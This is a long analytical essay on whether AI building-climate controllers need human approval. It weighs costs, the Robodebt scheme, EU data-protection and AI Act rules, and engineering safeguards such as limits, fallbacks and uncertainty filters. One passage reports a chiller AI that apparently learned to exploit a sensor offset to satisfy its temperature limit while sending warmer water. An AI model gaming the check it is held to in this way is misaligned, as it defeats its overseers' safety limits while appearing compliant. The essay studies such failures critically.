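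The article offers little evidence for the danger. It cites no case of an AI mishandling smoke fans or doors, and its only incident, a 2023 ransomware attack on the building-controls company Johnson Controls, was not an AI failure. But inspectors can check smoke fans without waiting for a fire, and the article's point about updates applies to any software-controlled building.

It is harder to decide what the inspector would certify. A controller that retrains every day will be a different model within a week, and an annual inspection would miss a bad update in month three. It would make more sense to certify the parts that should stay fixed, such as the operating limits, the fallback and the separation between climate control and smoke control, and to require a new test whenever someone changes them. Comfort settings could then vary within those limits. Such inspections would allow full automation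 and might make it easier for an owner to justify.

### Where the two views part

Supporters of autonomy within fixed limits can accept most of this and still object to routine approval, because it does little about several of the agencies' own concerns. Drift is too gradual to show in any single decision, an approver often relies on the same faulty reading as the AI, and someone who hacks the BMS won't submit changes for approval. Independent sensors and logs would help more, and a system that acts alone can have both, along with its limits and fallback. Sheh and Stanley's examples of more trustworthy AI include optimisation systems that reduce their performance gracefully in bad conditions and alert human supervisors, which is close to what Google built.

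A good reason to keep a person in the decision is that limits on the AI cover only the hazards someone foresaw. If contractors are spraying solvent next to the building's air intake and no sensor measures solvent, the AI detects only mild weather and opens the dampers to save on cooling. A facilities manager who knows about the work would refuse, but only if they connected the request on the screen with the contractors outside. It might be safer to have the manager close the dampers when the work starts and stop the AI from reopening them.

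The earlier test for whether approval is worth its cost can show what the disagreement is about. Let $g$ be the share of harmful decisions that automatic limits stop, and let $f$ now be the share of the remaining ones that an approver catches. Approval pays only if

$$p(1-g)fh > c$$

If limits stop 90% of harmful decisions and the illustrative numbers are the same as before (one harmful decision in 1,000, half of them caught, 33 cents per approval), approval is worth its cost only when the damage from a harmful decision, $h$, exceeds about 6,700 dollars instead of 670. If the approver catches only one in ten of the harmful decisions the limits miss, the threshold rises to about 33,000 dollars. For rare, dangerous actions such as overriding smoke control, $h$ can be far larger than that and a person would have to approve only a few a year, so the two sides have little reason to disagree about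 requiring approval.

For routine setpoints, they disagree about the values:

- How often do AI controllers choose badly in real buildings, including in weather they haven't seen before ($p$)?
- Do limits and fallbacks still work when a sensor fails or the network goes down ($g$)?
- Do people who check each decision catch the bad ones, or do they come to approve everything ($f$)? Experiments on human checking bear on this.
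- How much damage can a climate fault do before someone responds, and to whom ($h$)?

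## The case for drawing the line at people's rights, and how the law draws it

The approval test assigns a cost to each harmful decision and compares it with the cost of checking. A third view focuses on the person affected. It would let a machine act alone on equipment, but if a decision settles what someone owes, receives or may do, it would require that the person get reasons and a human who can reconsider the case, even where the cost comparison favours automation. European data protection law has a similar rule. The view is attractive for building owners because it would let nearly all climate control run without approval.

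### Two systems with one design

Errors in two automated systems can have very different consequences even when the systems share the same design. For example, two systems might each take in data, run a calculation, act on the result without approval and send unusual cases to a person. One sets the temperature of a meeting room, while the other compares welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records and demands repayment of any difference.

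| | Room temperature | Welfare debt |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears an error | Everyone in the room, mildly, and the owner through complaints and energy bills | One person, often with little money |
| Does it show in a measurement? | Usually, on a thermometer | No, because a false debt looks like a true one in the system's data |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, within hours | Partly: the agency can refund money but can't take back months of fear |
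| Is there a safe default? | Yes, the rule-based controller | Yes, claiming nothing until there is evidence of a debt |
| Does the person deserve reasons and a way to contest it? | Seldom: a call to the facilities manager is enough | Yes |

The first row probably matters most. The test $pfh > c$ works well when the organisation that pays for checking ($c$) also suffers the damage from a bad decision ($h$). That is roughly true of an office, where tenants will complain if the landlord lets the rooms get cold, and may leave. But when a welfare agency makes a bad decision, the recipient suffers the damage. If the agency counts only its own costs, it will check too little, and it may even record a false debt as money saved. A legal right to reasons and a review forces the agency to take some account of the recipient's loss.

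The second row doesn't always hold, since a faulty sensor can hide stale air. A second meter would reveal that fault, but a person's entitlement in March 2013 can't be measured with a meter, so someone has to work it out from payslips and the law.

### Robodebt

Australia ran the second system for more than four years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme began that year as a pilot and aimed to recover supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

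Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determined their benefit for that fortnight. The tax office had totals for much longer periods, often a whole year. If Robodebt found a mismatch between the two and the recipient didn't explain it, the system calculated a debt as if the person had earned the tax office's total in equal fortnightly amounts. Officials called this income averaging.

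A small example with invented benefit rules shows what goes wrong. Suppose the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. Someone who earns $y$ dollars in a fortnight should then receive

$$B(y) = \max\big(0,\; 500 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 100)\big)$$

A shop worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13. The worker truthfully reports no earnings for those fortnights and correctly receives 500 dollars in each. The system takes the tax office's total for the year, 26,000 dollars, and divides it by 26 to get 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Because $B(1{,}000)$ is only 50 dollars, it calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and sends a demand for 5,850 dollars to a worker who owes nothing.

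Averaging gives the right answer only when earnings are steady, and it can err in the recipient's favour. Someone on the benefit all year who earned 200 dollars in half the fortnights, nothing in the others, and reported none of it would owe 650 dollars. Their average is 100 dollars a fortnight, so the calculation finds no debt. Averaging was a poor way to detect overpayment because it could miss real debts as well as produce false ones, though only the second kind of error resulted in letters to recipients.

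Unsteady earnings are common among people on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose writer also prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, says that recipients of Newstart (for unemployed people) and Youth Allowance made up 75% of the people affected, and that between 20% and 40% of them had earnings while on the benefit. Others, like the shop worker, had earned money earlier or later in the same tax year.

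Counts of the people harmed by Robodebt vary, perhaps because they cover different groups. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that a 1.2 billion dollar settlement followed in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's official statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims and quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

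The money recovered works out at about 1,970 dollars a person. Suppose that a caseworker needed an hour, at 40 dollars, to ask for payslips and check a debt properly. If $h$ is only the money wrongly taken, checking pays whenever

$$pf > \frac{40}{1{,}970} \approx 0.02$$

or, put differently, whenever it stops a false debt in at least one case in 49. A method that misjudged anyone with a broken work history would surely have met that condition. So the cost calculation also called for a person here, provided that whoever did it counted the recipients' losses.

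The scheme had no equivalent of a sensor to detect wrong debts. The correct figures were in payslips and employers' records, which the averaging calculation didn't use. The government could easily measure how much money it recovered, but that total included false debts that frightened people had paid as well as true ones.

The scheme also had no working fallback. When information was missing, the safe response was to claim no debt, but the scheme averaged the recipient's income instead. The recipient then had to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Some people contested their debts and won, but each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the rule in place. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions struck down income averaging and several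 oversight bodies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A building would have the same problem if a technician overrode the same bad setpoint every morning and nobody corrected the controller. The consequences in Australia were far worse. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

None of this required AI, because the fault lay in a division that any official could have read and checked by hand. Holmes, in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", and The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. Engineers reasonably prefer a rule-based controller whose program they can read, but Robodebt's rule was readable and still protected nobody. This supports the claim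 that what a decision does to people matters more than the technology behind it.

### What data protection law forbids

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

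- There is a decision. The court reads this broadly, and it can include a measure or the result of a calculation.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

If all three hold, the court treats the decision as prohibited in principle, whether or not the person has complained. It is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about the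 logic involved.

Under these safeguards, a person typically reviews a decision afterwards and on request, so Article 22 doesn't require human involvement in every significant decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception can refuse a thousand loans overnight without anyone looking at them, as long as each applicant can get a real review.

The case began when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

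The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't have explained the score without knowing how it was calculated. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

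An organisation can't escape Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the system produces. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the authority to change the result, relevant training, independence, and enough information and time. Its example is a reviewer who must read 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute. An operator who must approve 288 setpoints a day may not be able to review them much more thoroughly.

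A room controller would very probably fall outside the ban, because its setpoint usually isn't about an identifiable person and an hour in a room two degrees too cool is much less serious than being refused a loan. But the SCHUFA reasoning could extend the ban to other uses of the same data. If a building's software scores each flat for wasteful heating, and the landlord relies heavily on that score when deciding whose lease to renew, the software company might be making the regulated decision, even though it never deals with the tenants and the landlord formally decides.

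The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act didn't change Article 22 of the GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Anyone relying on the contract exception should check which wording is in force. The article would still cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the change would matter much more to lenders than to building operators.

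### How the AI Act treats building control

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product that must undergo an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product, or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III.

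The Annex III entry closest to building climate control covers AI used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or "in the supply of water, gas, heating or ...", as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. These systems are included because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The test is danger, so nobody has to show that the system decided anything about an individual.

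Almost everything then depends on what counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, is meant to clarify the term. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if it is used solely for those purposes.

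An AI that chooses chilled-water setpoints in an office to save electricity is therefore not usually a safety component, but one that decides when to start the smoke fans is. An AI that reduces cooling in an intensive care unit is harder to classify, because its purpose is efficiency but its failure could hurt patients. It would probably count as a safety component under the last rule. But it still might not be high-risk, because a hospital that cools its own wards isn't obviously "supplying heating or electricity", and a cooling controller may not be part of any product that needs an outside assessment.

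The Commission's draft guidelines narrow the infrastructure category further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the organisation using the system must also be one that its government has designated a "critical entity". The same software could then be high-risk at the company that runs a city's district heating and unregulated in a private office tower. That makes sense if the concern is large-scale harm, but it could leave the people in the tower without the protection of the high-risk rules.

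The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists examples from the draft, none of them about a building's own climate control. The closest is an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk. An AI that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid isn't high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. An AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance isn't either, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. If the same reasoning applies to data-centre cooling, an owner with a separate, tested fallback has a better argument that the AI isn't a safety component. That would give owners another reason to build the kind of fallback that supporters of autonomy already recommend.

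Some of the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the amended law, such as an AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that the system's errors can affect grid stability and cause malfunctions in the electricity supply, but doesn't class it as high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct. Under the July rule, however, a system qualifies as high-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft dates from May, before the amendment, and isn't binding. It acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

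The product route matters more for equipment than for supervisory control. Gas appliances are on the list of regulated products, so an AI that supervises the flame in a boiler could be high-risk if the boiler needs an outside assessment. Machinery was on the same list until July 2026, when the amendment moved it to a separate regime. Under that regime, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

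Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

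Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk heating controller could comply while changing its own setpoints all day if it had a competent supervisor, a clear display, an override and a stop function. This arrangement is a human on the loop. So full automation, in the sense used here, is compatible with the strictest part of the Act that could apply to a heating plant.

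An owner also can't keep a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human approval step. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement doesn't prevent it from being high-risk. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement takes a decision outside the ban.

These duties aren't in force yet. They were due to start for the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October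 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then and the rest were still in development.

One of the Act's duties already applies to an ordinary office. Any organisation that uses an AI system in its work must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk class. Before July 2026, the Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Under the new wording, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For a landlord, the sensible minimum is that whoever is on duty knows what the controller is allowed to change and how to switch it off.

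### Where automation is compulsory

EU law restricts automated decisions about people but requires automated equipment in large buildings. The EU's 2024 buildings directive (Directive 2024/1275) requires member states to ensure that non-residential buildings have automation and control systems where this is technically and economically feasible. The deadline was the end of 2024 for buildings whose heating or air-conditioning has a rated output above 290 kilowatts, and is the end of 2029 for those above 70 kilowatts. At an assumed 70 watts per square metre, these thresholds correspond to buildings of about 4,100 and 1,000 square metres, so the lower threshold will cover many fairly modest offices.

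The systems must continuously monitor, log and analyse energy use and allow adjustments to it. They must also detect losses of efficiency, notify the person responsible for the building of possible improvements, and communicate with other equipment. Since 29 May 2026, the directive has also called for monitoring of indoor environmental quality.

A conventional BMS with fixed rules can meet all of these requirements, so the directive doesn't require anyone to install AI. It also has no rule on whether a person must approve setpoints. But it puts the sensors, logs and remote adjustment that an AI controller needs into most large buildings. Adding AI later may take little more than a software contract, and an owner could easily treat it as a routine upgrade, without reconsidering what the system may do on its own.

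### Oversight in proportion to risk

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* says that human oversight should be proportionate to the risk a system poses to individuals and society. High-risk processing needs formal and robust procedures, while lower-risk processing may justify lighter ones. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and covers decisions that affect people, so it applies to cooling plants only by analogy.

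For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, the EDPS suggests that at least two people check independently, with a set procedure for disagreements. Its other suggestions would suit equipment equally well. It suggests that operators have the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and that someone record and study every override. It also suggests reviewing human oversight whenever the system is updated, since earlier training may no longer apply.

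Auditors can also check a sample of logged decisions, and the EDPS gives 10% as an example. For a controller that acts 288 times a day, that is about 29 decisions. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the sample takes about 14 minutes, while approving all 288 would take 2.4 hours. A much smaller sample could be enough for a low-risk office. Sampling can't stop a bad decision in time, so it is suited to catching harm that builds up slowly through repetition.

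The EDPS says human oversight is no "silver bullet" and cannot substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS wants it kept out of use until it is fixed. An owner would struggle to meet that standard by adding human approval to an unreliable controller. If operators at a cooling plant have to reject the AI's setpoints several times a week, the owner should switch to the rule-based controller and find out why. Robodebt would have failed this standard early, since it depended on recipients to correct its errors.

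The checklist also asks for appeals that are easy to use and for feedback that leads to changes in the system, which Robodebt lacked.

### Rights and danger are different tests

The main objection to drawing the line at people's rights is that rights are the wrong test for sorting decisions, or at least only one of two that matter.

Even a trivial decision can affect a right. For example, a heating system might automatically add three euros to a tenant's bill whenever it detects an open window in winter. The charge changes what the tenant legally owes, and Article 22 sets no minimum amount for a legal effect. The tenant should be able to find out why the charge is there and dispute it. A system that makes no decisions about individuals can still raise privacy questions if it tracks who is in which room. The EDPS points out that the data protection rules for EU institutions apply to any system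 that processes personal data.

However, a decision can endanger people without being about any particular person. If an AI saves electricity by stopping the extract fans in an underground car park, carbon monoxide can build up and poison anyone there. Article 22 doesn't apply, because the system has used no personal data and singled no one out, and a right to contest the decision would come too late to help. People in the car park need a gas alarm that starts the fans whatever the AI has commanded.

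Health and life are rights too, as supporters of the view could point out. But if every physical hazard counts as a rights issue, the line no longer separates controlling a room's climate from making decisions about a person's debts. Someone would also still have to estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, which is the risk assessment the view was supposed to replace.

The AI Act seems to accept that two tests are necessary. Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure alongside employment, essential services, migration and justice. Infrastructure is there mainly because of physical danger, and most of the others are there because of what a decision can do to someone's rights. A public authority's AI for reclaiming benefits would come under essential services. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, because it isn't meant to cover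 software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

The two tests also lead to different safeguards. If a decision affects someone's rights, that person needs reasons, a way to contest it and a reviewer who can change the result, and these can usually come after the decision. Physical danger requires safeguards that work before or during the event, such as operating limits, independent alarms and a fallback, with human approval for the few actions where those aren't enough. A system can need both kinds of safeguard or, as with the meeting room, very few of either.

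The same command to the same equipment can require different safeguards depending on the reason for it. Closing a heating valve because a flat has reached 21 °C is ordinary control, but closing it because the tenant is behind with the rent carries out a decision about that person, and a dangerous one in January. A temperature limit written for ordinary control would not reveal that the valve was closed over unpaid rent. An owner can keep the two uses separate by giving the climate controller no access to rent or payment records and by logging the reason with each command.

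## Whether enforced limits, fallbacks and overrides can stand in for human approval

When nobody approves the AI's commands, automatic safeguards have to catch the bad ones. The case for autonomy depends on $g$, the share of harmful decisions that those safeguards stop, being high, and a single safeguard is unlikely to achieve that. A well-protected building therefore has several safeguards, which check sensor readings before the AI uses them, restrict the commands it can send, reject commands with bad predicted results, check each command again on site, slow down large changes and monitor what happens. If they all fail, a simpler controller or a person takes over.

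Google's eight mechanisms from 2018 covered most of these steps, but the company gave no figures on how often they worked. Luo and colleagues give more detail about the later chiller controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested, including what went wrong.

### Sensor readings and limits on commands

A bad reading can mislead a learning controller twice, because the controller acts on it and then learns from it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that runs on a small computer inside each building. One model forecasts the temperature that each cooling unit will measure five minutes later, and an RL controller sets the unit's chilled-water valve between 0 and 100% open.

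The software uses five checks to protect the forecasting model. It fills gaps in the readings with the unit's usual value for that time of day, forces temperatures into a plausible range and replaces anything that isn't a valid number. It also caps how much the model can learn from any one cycle and blocks a saved model from loading if it doesn't match the software. In replays of recorded hotel data, three one-cycle spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles, or 45 minutes.

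The checks miss readings that are wrong but plausible. Ali and colleagues concede that a false reading within the permitted range still shifts the model. A sensor that always reads half a degree low would pass all five checks, and the model would learn to treat its readings as normal.

Luo and colleagues found a lot of bad data at their first site, including stuck sensors, sudden jumps and physically impossible values. Some sensors used different units from the limits the team had written for them, a mistake that can disable a limit completely. If the maximum is set at 45 for degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports that temperature as 7 degrees Celsius, the software will never detect a violation. Automatic checks caught many problems during live control, but the team found others only by watching the AI closely or after the AI had lost control of the plant.

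The next safeguard restricts the commands the AI can give. The chiller controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions. At one site, it could set a chiller's target water temperature only between 40 and 52 °F (about 4.4 to 11.1 °C). The software removed forbidden actions before the neural networks compared any, so these limits held even when the networks were wrong. The limits typically reduced the combinations the AI had to consider from about 10 million, on a coarse grid of settings, to about 100,000, so people had ruled out roughly 99% of the options in advance.

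According to Luo and colleagues, a facility manager can easily tell whether something is wrong in a given situation, but struggles to list every unacceptable situation beforehand in mathematical form. The managers at the test sites had never needed to do this. One water temperature limit depended on six other measurements and manager-set values. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. At other times, the team noticed that the rule-based controller was doing things the AI wasn't allowed to do, and worked with Trane to relax the limits.

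The wrong limits that Luo and colleagues describe were too tight, probably because one that is too tight stops the AI or wastes energy, so someone investigates. A limit that is too loose or missing causes no trouble until it is needed. Human approval has an advantage here because a manager can recognise a bad situation on sight. But a manager can also spot bad decisions in a log. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the AI's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, and a manager who reviewed the AI's strangest decisions each week could use what they noticed to set new limits.

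### Limits on predicted results

The chiller controller also had 24 limits on the results of its actions, which it could enforce only by predicting those results. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each limited quantity would reach in the next 15 minutes. An action passed the filter $\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$ only if the average prediction ($\mu$), plus a margin for the networks' disagreement ($\alpha\sigma$), stayed within the limit ($u$). The team set the safety weight $\alpha$ to 1 and, in about 5% of cycles, let the AI try a less certain action that had passed the filter.

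Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 8.0 °C, and the AI is comparing three actions. (The numbers are invented, and the power figures include the penalty for disagreement about energy use.)

| Action | Predicted peak $\mu$ | Disagreement $\sigma$ | $\mu + \sigma$ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 °C | 0.1 °C | 7.0 °C | 420 kW |
| B | 7.6 °C | 0.3 °C | 7.9 °C | 390 kW |
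| C | 8.2 °C | 0.2 °C | 8.4 °C | 370 kW |

The filter rejects C, and the controller chooses B because it uses less power than A. If the networks' predictions for B had differed by 0.5 °C, the filter would have rejected B too, even with the same average prediction.

A weight of $\alpha = 1$ isn't very strict. If $\sigma$ measured the true uncertainty and the errors followed a normal distribution, an action that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. With $\alpha = 2$ that falls to about 2%, but B then scores 8.2 °C and fails, so the controller would have to choose A and use 30 kW more.

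Suppose the water sensor now reads 0.5 °C low. Once daily retraining has adjusted the networks to the error, they predict what the faulty sensor will read, so the three scores fall to 6.5, 7.4 and 7.9 °C. All three actions pass, and the system selects C because it uses the least power. The water reaches 8.2 °C while the sensor reads 7.7 °C. An alarm connected to that sensor does not go off, and the energy meter shows a 5% saving.

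Something like this happened in the live trials, apparently without harm. The sensor on the main supply pipe read 2 °F lower than the one inside a chiller, and the upper limit of 45 °F applied to the main sensor's reading. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, because the main sensor would then read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the chiller's sensor was right, the AI was exploiting a faulty sensor and sending out water 2 °F too warm. The networks cannot distinguish the two cases, but a technician with a reference thermometer can do so in a few minutes.

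Disagreement among the networks also can't reveal a mistake they all share. In early versions, the networks' predictions often didn't depend on the AI's actions at all. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so the old data contained little evidence of what changing them would do, and the networks could predict well from the state of the plant alone. A filter based on such networks can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions moved as engineers expected, then made that test the main condition for deploying a new model.

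Some decisions also affect the system for well over 15 minutes. The chillers weren't supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the AI would have had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for that decision instead of the networks.

Model predictive control has the same weakness, even though engineers often call its comfort limits "hard". In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of controller on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. They note that hard limits hold in the building only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. Sometimes no setting can satisfy the limits. The simulated house had no cooling, so once it was too warm, the controller could only wait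 for the temperature to fall. The researchers therefore had to implement the hard limit as a very large penalty for breaking it. Compared with the strictest of the ordinary penalties, the hard versions broke the comfort limits less but used 7 to 33% more energy. This result from a heated house may not carry over to a chiller plant, but in some buildings strict limits could plausibly use as much extra energy as the AI saves.

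### The two chiller trials

Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a plant that served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of busy and quiet days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each change of controller, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

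The AI's savings of about 9% and 13% are relative to rule-based controllers that engineers had improved while preparing the sites, so the comparison is fairly demanding.

The safety evidence is reassuring but limited. On average over one of the trials, the AI kept results within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The average could also hide one long or serious violation. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, with specialists from three companies paying close attention, so they don't show how the AI would perform in midsummer for an ordinary landlord without that help.

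The AI saved the most when it was cool outside and demand was low. On hot, busy days, the equipment ran close to its maximum capacity, so the AI had fewer choices. A cooling mistake would also matter most on those days. A cautious owner could switch the plant back to rule-based control above a certain outdoor temperature and might lose only a modest part of the savings.

### What a mathematical certificate proves

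A proof that a controller always stays within its limits would be better evidence than three months of staying within them. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for a simulated group of eight small houses in Morocco. The controller sets heating and cooling targets every ten minutes, and the temperature in each house has to stay between 20 and 26 °C.

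The argument starts from recorded examples. For each one, the researchers know the state of the houses and the temperatures ten minutes later. If the houses and the controller respond smoothly, a state close to a recorded one must lead to temperatures close to the recorded ones. The largest possible difference is

$$r = S_1 d_1 + S_2 d_2 + S_3 K d_3 + S_4 d_4$$

Each $d$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest recorded one. $S_1$ to $S_4$ are the most that the next temperatures can change in response to a change in, respectively, the current temperatures, other conditions such as weather and occupancy, the controller's settings, and outside disturbances. $K$ is the most that the controller's settings can change when the state changes. If every recorded example ends with temperatures at least $r$ inside the comfort range, then any nearby state also leads to temperatures inside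 the range. The same reasoning applies to every later ten-minute step, so houses that start within the range never leave it.

With the researchers' numbers,

$$r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997 \text{ °C}$$

Half the width of the comfort range is 3 °C, and Ziadi and colleagues report the difference between this and $r$, 2.003 °C, as the safety margin. The margin is how much larger $r$ could be before the proof became impossible whatever the recorded temperatures were. It doesn't mean that the houses stay 2 °C away from the limits.

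The theorem's logic is sound, but the evidence that the simulated houses meet its conditions is weaker. The recorded temperatures have to lie between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. Ziadi and colleagues report that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year, which isn't enough to show this. They calculated $K$ from the controller's weights, but they estimated the other four sensitivities from the largest responses in their data, which may not include the largest possible ones. If the true values of those four were twice as large, $r$ would be 1.994 °C and the recorded temperatures would have to stay between about 22 and 24 °C.

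The distances are also doubtful. The theorem requires every possible state to be near a recorded one, but the researchers measured how far each recorded state is from its nearest recorded neighbour. If the recorded temperatures were 21.0, 21.1, 24.9 and 25.0 °C, each would have a neighbour 0.1 °C away, but 23 °C would be at least 1.9 °C from all of them. With 84 variables describing the state of the houses, large gaps like this seem likely.

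The headline energy saving of 27.6% also came from a different controller than the certified one, and that controller left at least one house outside the comfort range 37.8% of the time. For certification, Ziadi and colleagues retrained the controller to give comfort 99% of the weight, because versions that gave energy more weight operated too close to the limits to certify. An earlier version of the certified controller saved 2.4%, with violations 15.4% of the time.

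Even a flawless certificate would apply only to a simulation in which people keep to a fixed timetable. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that its validity depends on their estimates and on the conditions the data cover. The proof would not cover a real house with a stuck valve or a drifting sensor.

### Local checks and gradual changes

The BMS ran its own safety checks on commands from the chiller controller and could modify them before they reached the equipment. Checks like these use different software on a different machine, so they still work if someone breaks into the AI's cloud service or an update introduces a bug. Calado Varela describes a similar arrangement at BrainBox AI, where an automatic system called the Guardian and a set of standard operating rules evaluate every command. But the Guardian is part of the AI architecture, so a failure there might disable both the AI and the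 Guardian.

If a local check changes a command, the system must report the change to the AI, which will otherwise learn from a command that the equipment never carried out. Ali and colleagues avoid this by recording the executed command, whoever issued it.

Running two safety systems on different software doesn't help if both read the same sensor. Suppose a building has three layers of protection and each stops 90% of harmful commands. If they fail independently, only 1 harmful command in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose 5% of harmful commands result from a faulty sensor that all three layers rely on. At least 50 in 1,000 then get through, and a fourth layer that relies on the same sensor, whether human or automatic, would barely reduce that number. A second sensor, with its own wiring and calibrated on a different date, would probably improve safety more.

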